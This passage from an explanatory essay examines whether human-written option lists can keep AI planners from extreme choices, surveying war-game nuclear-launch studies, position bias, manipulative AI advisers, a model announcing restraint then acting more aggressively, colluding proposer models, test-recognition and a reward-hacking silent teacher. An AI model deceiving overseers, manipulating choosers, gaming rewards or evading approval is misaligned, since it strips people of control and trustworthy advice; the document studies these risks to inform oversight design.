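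*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) separated the effects of the model and the scenario more cleanly. Nine models advised a nuclear power in the last round of a game, choosing a level of pressure from 0 (pass) to 10 (launch). The opponent had no nuclear weapons, so launching guaranteed victory. Touchent ran each model 30 times in each combination of three scenarios and four languages. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every combination. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when its side was level or ahead, but launched in 90% of runs when its side would otherwise lose.

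Models were more restrained in the largest of these experiments, which had no winner or loser. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 responses from eight models to scenarios written by experts in international relations. In the scenarios about escalation, each model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but chose to threaten their use 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model. On average, models chose one of these two options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States.

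| Experiment | Choice | How often models chose drastic options |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Up to three of 27 actions a day for 14 days | Nuclear actions: 0% to 0.2% of actions, or about 7% for GPT-4-Base |
| Payne | One of 30 options per turn | Tactical nuclear level or above: 95% of games |
| Touchent | One of 11 levels, once | Nuclear launch: 0% to 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | One of five options, once | Nuclear use: under 2% of responses |

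These rates are not directly comparable because some count actions and others count whole games. But they show that changing the model or the scenario can greatly change the result even when the list stays the same. The effect of the list itself is harder to judge because none of these researchers reran a crisis without the nuclear options.

These results are another reason to list only tolerable options. A model that ignores a terrible option in one scenario may choose it in another, so the water agency should not include "drain the basin" on the assumption that no sensible AI would pick it.

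### The order and wording of the options

A language model may pick a different option when the same list is reordered. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) reports performance gaps of roughly 13% to 75% on various tests when researchers reordered the answers. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), Zheng and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the labels on the options. The models they tested favoured particular letters, such as A, regardless of the answer beside them. An option's position also affected the choice, but less regularly.

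Some later models had the same weakness. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers moved the correct answer to each of four positions in turn and found that some models tended to avoid option D.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on newer models, with about 14,000 questions in English. If $e_k$ is a model's accuracy when the correct answer is always in position $k$, their measure of bias is

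$$\Delta = \max_k e_k - \min_k e_k$$

For the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, the gap reached 57 percentage points with one kind of prompt. For GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, it was between 1.5 and 8 points, depending on the prompt. Asking models to reason step by step usually reduced the gap, and it almost disappeared when DeepSeek-V3.2 reasoned at length before answering. The gap was often larger in other languages. GPT-5.2's was 21 points in Chinese, even with step-by-step reasoning.

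This measure can miss changes that cancel out. If moving the correct answer turns 10% of a model's results from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, the gap is zero, even though a fifth of the results changed. The questions also had correct answers, so a capable model had a basis for choosing other than the order. The water agency's six strategies may be so close in quality that a slight preference for the first one determines which the model picks.

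Jensen and colleagues asked questions that had no correct answers and shuffled the options every time. In the escalation scenarios, each of the five positions in the list received between 17% and 23% of the choices, close to the 20% expected if position did not matter. In the arms-control scenarios, which offered two options, Llama 4 Maverick picked the second one listed 65% of the time.

Shuffling the options prevents a bias towards one position from consistently favouring the same option, but it does not make the answers consistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked each model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. The researchers had also set the models to answer with some randomness, so the order of the options was probably not the only cause.

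The agency could present its six strategies in six orders, so that each strategy appears once in every position. If recycling wins all six times, its position on the list is unlikely to be the reason. If the winner keeps changing, the AI may rate the strategies almost equally or may be unable to tell them apart. Either is a good reason for the agency's board to examine the choice.

Wording is harder to deal with, because nobody can try every possible wording. In Touchent's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs when its side was already winning, but in no Japanese runs. Touchent then kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% in Japanese. The options and rules were the same, but the model was more likely to mention moral concerns in Japanese.

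Jensen and colleagues added to the escalation scenarios sentences that warned of a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike. When the strike mentioned was strategic, the added sentences increased the rate of nuclear threats and use by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 4 for two other models, with no significant effect on the remaining five. An engineer who describes one strategy as "proven" and another as "experimental" could similarly influence a planner's choice without meaning to, and an AI that drafts the descriptions could do so on purpose.

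Errors like these are much less serious when every option on the list is acceptable. If the order of the list leads the AI to choose underground storage when recycling is slightly better, the agency loses a little money. The same bias could be catastrophic if one of the options is a nuclear launch.

### When nothing on the list is good

The engineers may write six strategies that have all become unsuitable by the time the AI chooses. Ideally, the AI would tell the engineers that none of the strategies is suitable, but in these experiments, models usually picked one anyway.

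Jensen and colleagues asked models to return one of the listed answers, and they almost always did. GLM-4.7 failed most often, but only about 200 of its more than 47,000 responses gave no valid answer, and only five were explicit refusals. Touchent found that several models would refuse if asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models answered when the same decision was a move in a game.

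A model that picks a listed option might recommend something else if allowed to. Jensen and colleagues reran a small sample of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, and let models that chose it recommend an alternative. Models chose it in 12 of 64 responses about escalation and 28 of 72 responses on other subjects. They chose it most often on arms control, where the only other options were to cooperate or not. Models rejected both in 14 of 24 responses, and each time they recommended cooperating on certain conditions.

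Most of the alternatives were close to something already on the list. Two experts independently recorded which listed option each alternative most resembled. For 28 of the 40 alternatives, at least one expert named the option that the same model had chosen most often when "None of the above" was not offered. Of the other 12, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force. Models tended to use "None of the above" to combine listed options or attach conditions to them. The test was small, and it used incomplete lists rather than lists with no acceptable option.

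The water agency could learn from such answers. If the AI keeps rejecting both "build a desalination plant" and "do not build one", the engineers may need to write an option to build the plant only if the reservoirs fall below a set level. But the AI should not be able to carry out its own alternative, because that would bring back open search. A "none of these" with no explanation only adds a seventh entry to the list, which raises the bits of selection from about 2.6 to 2.8.

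If the AI has aims of its own, even a plain refusal gives it some influence, because it could keep rejecting lists until the engineers wrote an option it liked. The agency can prevent this by limiting the number of refusals or by having its board choose after the first one.

The option "keep things as they are" settles the decision instead of returning it to people. It may also be a bad choice, since an agency that changes nothing during a long drought may run out of water.

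Models seem to choose inaction less often when it carries a penalty. The nearest equivalent in Payne's games was "Return to Start Line", which meant pulling all forces back to their pre-crisis positions. Models chose it 45 times (6.9%) in a game where holding back usually lost territory. Jensen and colleagues' questions had no such penalty, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose "No escalation" in 58% of its responses about escalation. But it also chose nuclear use more often than any other model, at 1.9%.

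Neither experiment compared the same list with and without the option of doing nothing, so they cannot show how much that option helps. Researchers could test this by giving a model a list of harmful options, then adding "keep things as they are" to one copy of the list and "none of these" to another. If the model still picked a harmful option from the longer lists, adding a safer option would not be enough protection on its own.

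### Feeds that select what people have written

Social media companies already use AI on a huge scale to choose among posts written by people. A feed's ranking algorithm determines which posts people see first, often by predicting which ones they will click on, like or reply to.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with one that showed the newest posts first. They found that engagement ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, and that users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected for them.

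The ranking also changed whose posts people saw. In the first ten posts of each feed, the account of Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, appeared 1,236 more times under engagement ranking than in the chronological feed. The next largest increase was 144. Reuters had the largest decrease, at 518, and about two-thirds of the 25 accounts that lost the most were news organisations. Part of this difference may come from using a chronological feed as the baseline, which favours accounts that post often, as news organisations do.

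The selection could therefore do harm even though people had written every post. A single angry post may do little damage, but a feed that picks angry posts day after day can change what people think their political opponents are like. The water agency's maintenance jobs posed the same problem, since each job was safe on its own but some combinations were not.

A feed is much less restricted than the lists that AI safety researchers propose. Nobody checks every post to make sure it is acceptable, and the algorithm has far more than six to choose from. Picking ten posts from 1,000 takes about 78 bits of selection, even without counting their order, and the algorithm picks again every time someone refreshes the feed.

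Writers can also adapt to the algorithm. People who notice that angry posts get more attention may write more of them, which gradually changes the posts the algorithm has to choose from. The same could happen to an option list that people rewrite every year. If the agency's AI always chooses the strategy with the fewest shortage days, engineers who want their ideas adopted may start designing strategies to minimize shortage days.

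### More capable planners

An algorithm can rank posts by expected engagement without a long-term plan. A more capable planner could select today's posts to change what someone will want to read next month. When advising a water agency, it could favour a project that would make the agency more dependent on the planner's advice.

Payne's games hint at such behaviour. Before each action, a model announced what it intended to do. Claude Sonnet 4's low-level actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but 70% of its mid-level actions were more aggressive than announced. Payne interprets this as building trust when the stakes were low and exploiting it when they were high. Some of the difference would appear without any such plan, because a more aggressive action is more likely to exceed whatever the model announced.

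None of these experiments tested a planner that could predict each option's results in detail and work towards its own goal over many years. Better reasoning would probably reduce some of these problems, as it reduced the effect of answer order. It could also help a planner with other aims find the listed option that best served those aims.

A more capable model may also be better at recognising a test, so it might act differently in a game like Touchent's than in a real crisis. It might launch in the game but refuse when its choices have real effects, or show restraint only in the game.

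## What changes when AI helps to write the list?

People wrote the lists in those experiments, but an agency short of time will want an AI to help write its own. Drafting options is slow, and people often miss more than half of the options they would want. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) gives as one reason organisations adopt AI that a model can propose options that would otherwise take a costly search to find.

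AI help can improve people's work. Anthropic ran a trial in which professional analysts worked with an AI agent. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese press report on the trial, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65.

But whoever drafts a list has power over whoever chooses from it. Park warns that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority, even if managers approve every decision.

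### Take it or leave it

The standard model of this power comes from local budgets. In Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), an official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget and residents vote yes or no. If they vote no, a fallback budget set by law takes effect. The official, whom economists call the *agenda setter*, wants the largest budget that voters will accept.

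Suppose the typical voter's ideal budget is 50, the fallback is 20, and the voter dislikes overspending as much as underspending. The fallback is 30 too low, so the voter will accept anything up to 30 too high. A setter who wants more than that proposes 80 and gets it. In general, a voter with ideal $x$ and fallback $q$, where $q$ is below $x$, accepts any increase up to

$$x + (x - q) = 2x - q$$

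A worse fallback gives the setter more power. If the fallback is 0, the setter can get 100, but if it is 40, the setter can get only 60.

Before 1987, the fallback for Oregon's school districts was often very low or zero. For the next few years, it was at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal find in *The twilight of the setter?* that this change sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. But the model doesn't fit everywhere. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 school districts in New York and found that large districts behaved more like budget-maximisers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted.

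The water agency would face the same problem if an AI both drafted the list and made the final choice, while the board only struck out options it considered worse than doing nothing. The AI could list a plan at 80, the board would let it through, and the AI would pick it. If engineers had written options between 35 and 65, the highest the AI could have picked was 65. Letting the board make the final choice would not help much if the AI still wrote every option, because the AI could list only 80, 85, 90 and 95, and the board would pick 80.

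One remedy is to let the board amend the options. Voters usually cannot do this, which is why Garrett and McCubbins, in *When Voters Make Laws*, say they face a Hobson's choice between, for example, overcrowded schools and whatever bond is on the ballot. Another remedy is to improve the fallback. If the engineers write one decent plan at 45 before the AI drafts anything, the board can reject every plan above 55.

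Both remedies require the board to understand what it reads. Lupia (1992) modelled voters who know the status quo better than the proposal. According to a summary on adambrown.info, a setter who knows that voters will be unsure what the proposal contains should propose exactly what it wants. Endorsements from people the voters trust can partly make up for this missing knowledge, so the agency could ask an independent hydrologist to comment on each option.

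### Recommendations a model will not make

An AI can also narrow a list unintentionally, because its developer has trained it to favour some recommendations over others. Park's *behavioural feasible set* is the range of recommendations that an organisation can get from a model. The organisation can rewrite its prompts but cannot change the model's training.

Park wrote 20 business dilemmas with two options each. One option matched values that developers train into models, such as safety or honesty, and the other served the company's interests. In one dilemma, a food company finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and it can either keep producing and monitor the problem or stop and find the source. Park put each dilemma to each model 50 times without pressure, then 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: duty to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition.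 Park counted a reversal when a model that had favoured the trained-in option without pressure mostly chose the other one under pressure.

| Model | Dilemmas where it first favoured the trained-in option | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before instruction and alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after that training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
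| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

Park also calculates how far a model has to move to reverse. If it picks the trained-in option with probability $p$, the smallest KL divergence that brings it to even odds is

$$\frac{1}{2} \ln \frac{1}{4p(1-p)}$$

This is 0.51 when $p$ is 90% and 1.61 when $p$ is 99%, so a strong preference is much harder to reverse. But the starting preference doesn't explain everything, because GPT and Claude both chose the trained-in option every time without pressure, yet GPT reversed 15 times as often under pressure. Neither reversed in any dilemma about physical safety or honesty. In dilemmas about harm to third parties, GPT reversed in 78% of cases and Claude in 11%. An agency that changes its supplier may therefore also change which options it hears about.

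In a second experiment, the two Llama models ranked the interests of five groups in business decisions. Before the extra training, the model put shareholders first 69% of the time and customers first 8% of the time. Afterwards, it put shareholders first 28% of the time and customers first 42% of the time. The rankings were about as far from equal treatment as before, so the training mostly changed which groups the model favoured.

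These were small models, and the untrained Llama chose the trained-in option 49% of the time on average, so it may have been answering almost at random. That would make its many reversals weak evidence of flexibility. Refusing to reverse can also be what people want from an AI that advises on contaminated food. The main limitation here is that Park supplied both options, so the experiments measured what models recommend rather than what they put on a list. A model that never recommends an option in 50 attempts may well leave it out of a draft list, but to test this, researchers would have to ask models to write lists for the same dilemmas.

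### From supplying facts to writing every option

An AI can influence a list without writing any of the options. The water agency might ask it only for cost estimates and rainfall forecasts, then have engineers write all six strategies using them.

The Anthropic trial suggests that even this gives the AI a lot of influence. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) asked 50 specialists to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to expand or end a programme. The specialists made four choices about method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible answers. A coin flip decided which answer the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The specialists, who did not know about the coin flip, chose the agent's answer 86% of the time.

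A coin flip also decided which final recommendation the agent favoured, but this had a smaller effect, about 17 percentage points, which could have been chance. Knowing the agent's sides on the four earlier choices was enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An AI that helps to prepare the evidence may therefore determine the conclusion without needing to argue for it.

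When the specialists justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Both answers were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. The 82% figure comes from an exploratory analysis, and *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

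An AI that supplies facts may also reinforce what people already believe. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 participants, found that if an argument supported the user's initial leaning, a chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise it. If the engineers all wrongly believe that the underground basin refills quickly, the AI will tend to give them more reasons to think so.

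At the next level of involvement, the AI writes the full text of an option. An engineer writes "desalination plant at the old power station" and the AI expands it to ten pages, making many decisions that the engineer left open. People rarely change such drafts. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 people in the UK gave their views on political proposals, and an AI turned those views into text. They were asked to edit the text until it matched their opinion, but changed it only 23% of the time, and most changes were minor. Even when the AI had seen only a rating from 0 to 100, they changed the text less than 30% of the time.

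*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) describes what may happen when people write the list with AI. In interviews and records of 1,291 writing sessions, writers judged the AI's suggestions instead of coming up with ideas. They felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

An AI might instead propose some of the options itself. Suppose engineers write five strategies, and the AI adds the best-scoring of a million drafts. If all the scores come from the same distribution, the chance that any of the engineers' strategies beats the AI's is about five in a million. When the AI then picks by the same score, it will almost always pick its own strategy, so adding even one option found this way has nearly the same effect as open search.

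When the AI proposes every option, people can still review them, but review is much weaker against searched plans than against ordinary ones. Suppose again that one plan in 10,000 scores superbly and is disastrous. An AI that searches a million plans and submits the top six will probably submit six disasters. If the engineers catch each one 90% of the time, independently, the chance that at least one gets through is

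$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 47\%$$

With six randomly drawn plans and the same reviewers, it would be about 0.006%.

How much an AI can help before the list stops being human depends on what people want the list to do. If they want it to limit the errors of a well-meaning AI, nobody should select the options for their scores. An AI can still help draft them if it writes plans much as an engineer would, without access to the score, and the agency uses its first drafts instead of picking the best of many. Once the AI searches for high-scoring plans, the list no longer provides this protection, even if an engineer signs off on every plan.

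If the AI may have aims of its own, much less of its help is acceptable, because it could steer the engineers through the facts it gives them. The agency would need facts from a source the AI does not control, and engineers who could have written and defended each option without its help.

### How easily AI changes people's minds

The danger from an AI that steers people depends partly on how persuadable they are, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study of nearly 20,000 conversations, frontier models moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that nothing similar has appeared outside such studies.

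A field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), may explain part of the gap. Some of its 3,160 participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved their opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinions by 21 points.

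Velez and colleagues conclude that studies of open persuasion probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into that kind of conversation. This is less reassuring for an agency that drafts its options with an AI, because its engineers will start the conversation themselves when they ask the AI which strategies it recommends and why.

They may also put up little resistance. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which people discussed a matter of opinion with a language model that some of them believed was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more.

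*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment most like choosing from an option list. Its 233 participants rated four options for everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after talking to an AI adviser. One option was the best, and some of the advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse one. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that these advisers shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions. At least three-quarters of participants still called them helpful. Having a person make the final choice is therefore a weak safeguard if the AI that wrote the options also explains them.

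In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot had less influence on all 60 of the policy issues tested when people were warned that it intended to persuade them, while a label had a small effect. But the agency can give that warning only if it knows what the AI is trying to achieve.

### Competing proposers and critics

Some researchers accept that AI will write the plans and look for other ways to keep people in charge. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Eric Drexler proposes that several generative models suggest different plans, other models criticise the plans and help people choose one, and a third group carries it out within a fixed budget and schedule. He compares this to how people already use language models, generating many outputs and discarding most of them. The work is divided by role, so a model of any ability could fill each role.

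In the budget example, a second proposer can remove the setter's monopoly. If one AI wants a large budget and another wants a small one, each has to propose a budget closer to 50 than the other's to win the board's vote, so the result should be near 50. But if both want a large budget, both can propose 80, and neither has a reason to offer less. A second proposer helps only if the two AIs want different things or if each wants its own proposal to win. If each wants its own proposal to win, they compete to please the board, and the board may most prefer a plan whose faults it cannot see.

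Commenters on Drexler's post raised related objections. One pointed out that nothing rules out collusion between the models, and that a system of well-behaved parts can still drift toward outcomes nobody wanted, as a company of decent people sometimes does. Others doubt that dividing the work avoids the hard problem, because the model that writes the plans has to be very capable and people still have to align it.

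Another commenter argued that choosing between proposals gives people very little say. Even if they could read four billion proposals, their choice would carry only 32 bits, while a single proposal contains thousands. The commenter suggested that people compare two drafts at a time and have the AI revise its approach after each comparison, with each comparison adding at most one bit. This would give people much more influence over the details. It would also fit the plan more closely to whatever impresses the reviewers, so over-optimisation could return, with their judgement as the score.

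### Asking before acting

The AI researcher John Schulman suggested a different arrangement in a 2023 talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*. The AI would have to ask a person for approval before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons, benefits and drawbacks rather than just click "OK", so the AI might need to teach them the background and even quiz them. Schulman thought developers could start on this immediately because it would already help with problems such as phishing.

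Schulman called the idea deeply flawed. He argued that approval slows everything down, so there will be pressure to drop it. He also argued that regulators may demand human approval where it serves no purpose, much as New York's subway trains still have conductors because the conductors' union lobbied for them.

The proposal also assumes that developers have mostly succeeded in making AI do what they intend, since the AI itself enforces the rule. An AI with other aims could decide that an action was not consequential. It would also write both the lesson and the quiz, and a person can pass a quiz on a one-sided lesson. When asked for approval, the person can only accept or reject the AI's plan, so they may approve a plan at 80 because the only alternative is a fallback at 20. The agency could reduce these problems by having someone else write the quiz and by requiring the AI to present a good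 plan from the engineers beside its own.

Requiring a reviewer's approval can even make decisions worse when the AI is trustworthy. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) models a human reviewer who has extra information but different preferences. Suppose the agency wants to restrict water use whenever the chance of drought is above 40%, but its reviewer approves restrictions only above 60%. The AI puts the chance at 50%. If the reviewer's own knowledge would move that estimate to either 45% or 55%, the reviewer refuses in both cases, although the agency would want restrictions. If it would move the estimate to either 30% or 70%, asking the reviewer is worthwhile, because both the reviewer and the agency would reject restrictions at 30% and want them at 70%.

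## How does a written list compare with other limits on optimisation?

Researchers have proposed other ways to stop an AI from pursuing its score to extremes, and most of them let the AI write its own plans.

### Picking at random from the best plans

A *quantilizer* picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution of actions. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For the water agency, the trusted distribution might be the plans that its engineers would plausibly write. Suppose a program generates 10,000 of these plans and an AI scores them. A 0.1-quantilizer discards the lowest-scoring 90% and picks one of the remaining 1,000 at random.

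If $D(a)$ is the chance of plan $a$ under the trusted distribution and $q$ is the fraction kept, the chance that the quantilizer picks $a$ is

$$Q(a) \;\leq\; \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

A $q$-quantilizer makes no plan more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution, so the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of drawing from that distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the limit as 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples containing one rotten one. If one of the 10,000 plans would ruin the groundwater basin and has the highest score, an AI that takes the highest-scoring plan will certainly pick it, while the 0.1-quantilizer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking it.

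A planner that takes the best option from a list of ten is a 0.1-quantilizer, because the top 10% of ten equally likely options is a single option. It therefore has the same bound on harm as other 0.1-quantilizers, ten times the list's average.

The quantilizer does slightly better than picking the best of ten options if those options are random draws from the engineers' plans. In the earlier example where true value and error vary equally, its choice has an average true value of 1.24, compared with 1.09 for the best of ten. Taylor proved that no other method does better under the same limit on expected harm. However, people can read ten plans and remove any that would ruin the basin, but they won't read 10,000. An agency would also find it hard to explain to farmers why it chose a thirty-year plan at random.

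The agency could combine the two methods by quantilizing over its own list. If energy turns out to be costly, its four original strategies have regrets of 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 2.5 billion dollars. An AI with a badly wrong score might choose desalination, with a regret of $2.5 billion. A 0.5-quantilizer picks one of the two top-scoring strategies with equal probability, so its average regret cannot exceed $1.65 billion. If the score is right, this random choice costs the agency only $0.05 billion on average.

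*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the bound can fail if the score misses benefits as well as harms. Suppose the score misses a benefit of 10 in half of the engineers' plans and a harm of 10 in the other half. These average to zero, so the plans look harmless as a group. But if the harmful plans have the higher scores, a 0.5-quantilizer does harm of 10 every time. If missed benefits can be of any size, only plain imitation of the engineers has a guarantee.

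Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In a pinball game, for instance, an AI could keep scoring forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three tasks, quantilizers trained on human play did better by the true standard than AIs trained to maximise the score. However, they clearly beat plain imitation only in the task of making a one-legged robot hop, and did somewhat worse in the other two, so most of the benefit seems to have come from copying people.

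Like a written list, a quantilizer is a weaker limit when choices repeat. An AI that quantilizes separately every year can assemble a sequence of actions that no engineer would have been likely to write.

### Aiming for a target

Simon's satisficing doesn't rule out extremes, because a standard of "good enough" sets no upper limit. An AI could meet its threshold by maximising the score or, as MIRI points out, by building another AI that maximises it. A quantilizer would probably avoid building such an AI if doing so is very unlikely under its trusted distribution.

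Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, describe an agent that aims for a range with both an upper and a lower limit. People specify which expected totals are acceptable on one or more measures, for example ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each.

With a single measure, the agent first works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach after each action. If the action it is considering would take it too high, it mixes that action with one that would take it too low. Suppose the water agency wants to have an expected 100,000 acre-feet in underground storage within ten years. One project would store 120,000 and another 90,000. The agent picks the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, because

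$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 120{,}000 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 90{,}000 = 100{,}000$$

The agent takes the total for the project it picked as its new target and repeats the process at the next decision. Dima and colleagues prove that the expected total falls within the range if the range is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct.

However, an AI can meet an average target through extreme behaviour. If it has to keep a reservoir half full on average, it could choose at random between emptying it and letting it overflow. Many different plans can usually meet a target, so Dima and colleagues suggest using safety criteria to choose among them. The agent could prefer actions that make the total less variable, resemble a default way of acting, or keep it out of situations where a malfunction could cause chaos. They advise against maximising any of these criteria, since that could bring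 back extreme behaviour, and favour some randomness instead.

A target removes the reward for going to extremes. The plan that makes water extremely hard to order has almost no shortage days, so it misses a target of two to five a year. But a milder plan that deters only some farms from ordering could meet that target. A faulty simulator also remains a problem, because the guarantee depends on the model being accurate.

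A modest goal can still give an AI a reason to resist people. If it has to keep the reservoir at 60% as reliably as possible, anyone who might interfere threatens that goal. Dima and colleagues' agent only needs to get the average right, which weakens this motive, but giving more weight to low variability would strengthen it. Their numerical experiments measured how much computation part of the method needs, so they are not evidence about whether the method makes an AI safer.

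### Copying people

*Embedded Agency* asks where a quantilizer's trusted distribution would come from. An obvious source is a model that predicts what people would do. An AI could also act on those predictions directly, without using the score.

Arbital's *Against mimicry*, by Paul Christiano, says that having an AI copy people is very attractive because a perfect copycat would not scheme to take over the world unless its user would. But exact copying breaks down when people and machines have different abilities. Suppose a person stacks some blocks in three seconds, but knocks them over in 5% of attempts. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but can knock them over just as a person does. By most natural measures of similarity, the robot's best imitation is to knock the blocks over every time.

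In the Arbital post *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes to fix this by having the person adapt too. Hugh is a human, Arthur is an AI, and Eva is another AI that tries to tell them apart. Hugh always completes the task, but he tries to do it in a way that Eva will mistake for Arthur's, while Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. In the block example, Hugh could slow down to ten seconds, which Arthur can match.

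If training succeeds, Arthur can do whatever he and Hugh can both do in ways that Eva cannot tell apart. This may be less than either can do alone. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur will not learn to move at all.

At the water agency, an engineer and an AI would each write a thirty-year plan, and the evaluator would guess which one the AI wrote. The engineer might avoid relying on hunches from site visits, because the AI could not reproduce them. The AI could write a complete plan, down to the route of the brine pipe. It would also have no reason to exploit the agency's score, because nobody would reward it for low costs or few shortage days. But its plans would be about as good as one engineer's, while an AI choosing from a written list can use its better predictions to find the best of several plans.

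### When a model of people is not close enough

Developers of language models usually train a model to imitate human text, then train it to score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues also used for best-of-n.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, explain how this can fail. A careful predictor stays open-minded in situations it has never seen. Suppose the agency's engineers would never drain the groundwater basin. If a drought and a pipeline failure combine in a way that the model has no data on, it may still give draining the basin a chance of 1 in 1,000. Compared with the engineers' real behaviour, an AI that drains the basin is infinitely far away. Compared with the model, its KL divergence is only

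$$\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$$

An AI with a limit of 10 could therefore drain the basin every time this happened.

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealised predictor that considers every possible computer program. After a new kind of event, an AI can switch to nearly the highest-scoring behaviour with a KL divergence from the predictor that depends mainly on how easy the event and the goal are to describe. The divergence does not grow as the AI continues that behaviour. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

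They also experimented with the language model Mixtral. An AI played a teacher in a conversation and earned a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a KL limit of 20 for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back. Starting the silence used much of the limit, but continuing it used little. Another AI, GPT-3.5, compared these conversations with ones from the original model and rated the original's better 89% of the time. With a limit of 10, it still rated the original's better 85% of the time.

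The experiment produced poor teaching rather than a disaster, and it did not test every step of the theory. Its limits were also much looser than a short list. A KL divergence of 20 is enough to pick the best of 1.3 billion answers, while picking the best of ten takes only 1.4.

Even a tight KL limit is weaker than a quantilizer's limit, because it averages over actions instead of capping each one. A 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of about 2.3 from its trusted distribution. In the example above, an AI free to choose any distribution within a KL limit of 2.3 could drain the basin 43% of the time, while the quantilizer would do so at most 1% of the time.

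Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator that considers several plausible models of the people it copies. It gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them gives, and asks for help with whatever probability is left over. Suppose the agency has two plausible models of its engineers:

| Action | First model | Second model | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut deliveries | 70% | 50% | 50% |
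| Buy water | 30% | 45% | 30% |
| Drain the basin | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | 20% |

If one of the models is right, an AI that stays close to the cautious imitator is at least as close to the real engineers. In theory, the need for help declines over time. But nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and the AI would probably miss some of the best plans that people would never think of.

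Imitating people without optimising a score may be safer. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that an advanced AI trained only to imitate people could cause human extinction, including the argument that it might learn to deceive its trainers. An option list avoids the problem of novel situations differently, because it contains what people wrote instead of a model's guess at what they might write.

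### Approving one step at a time

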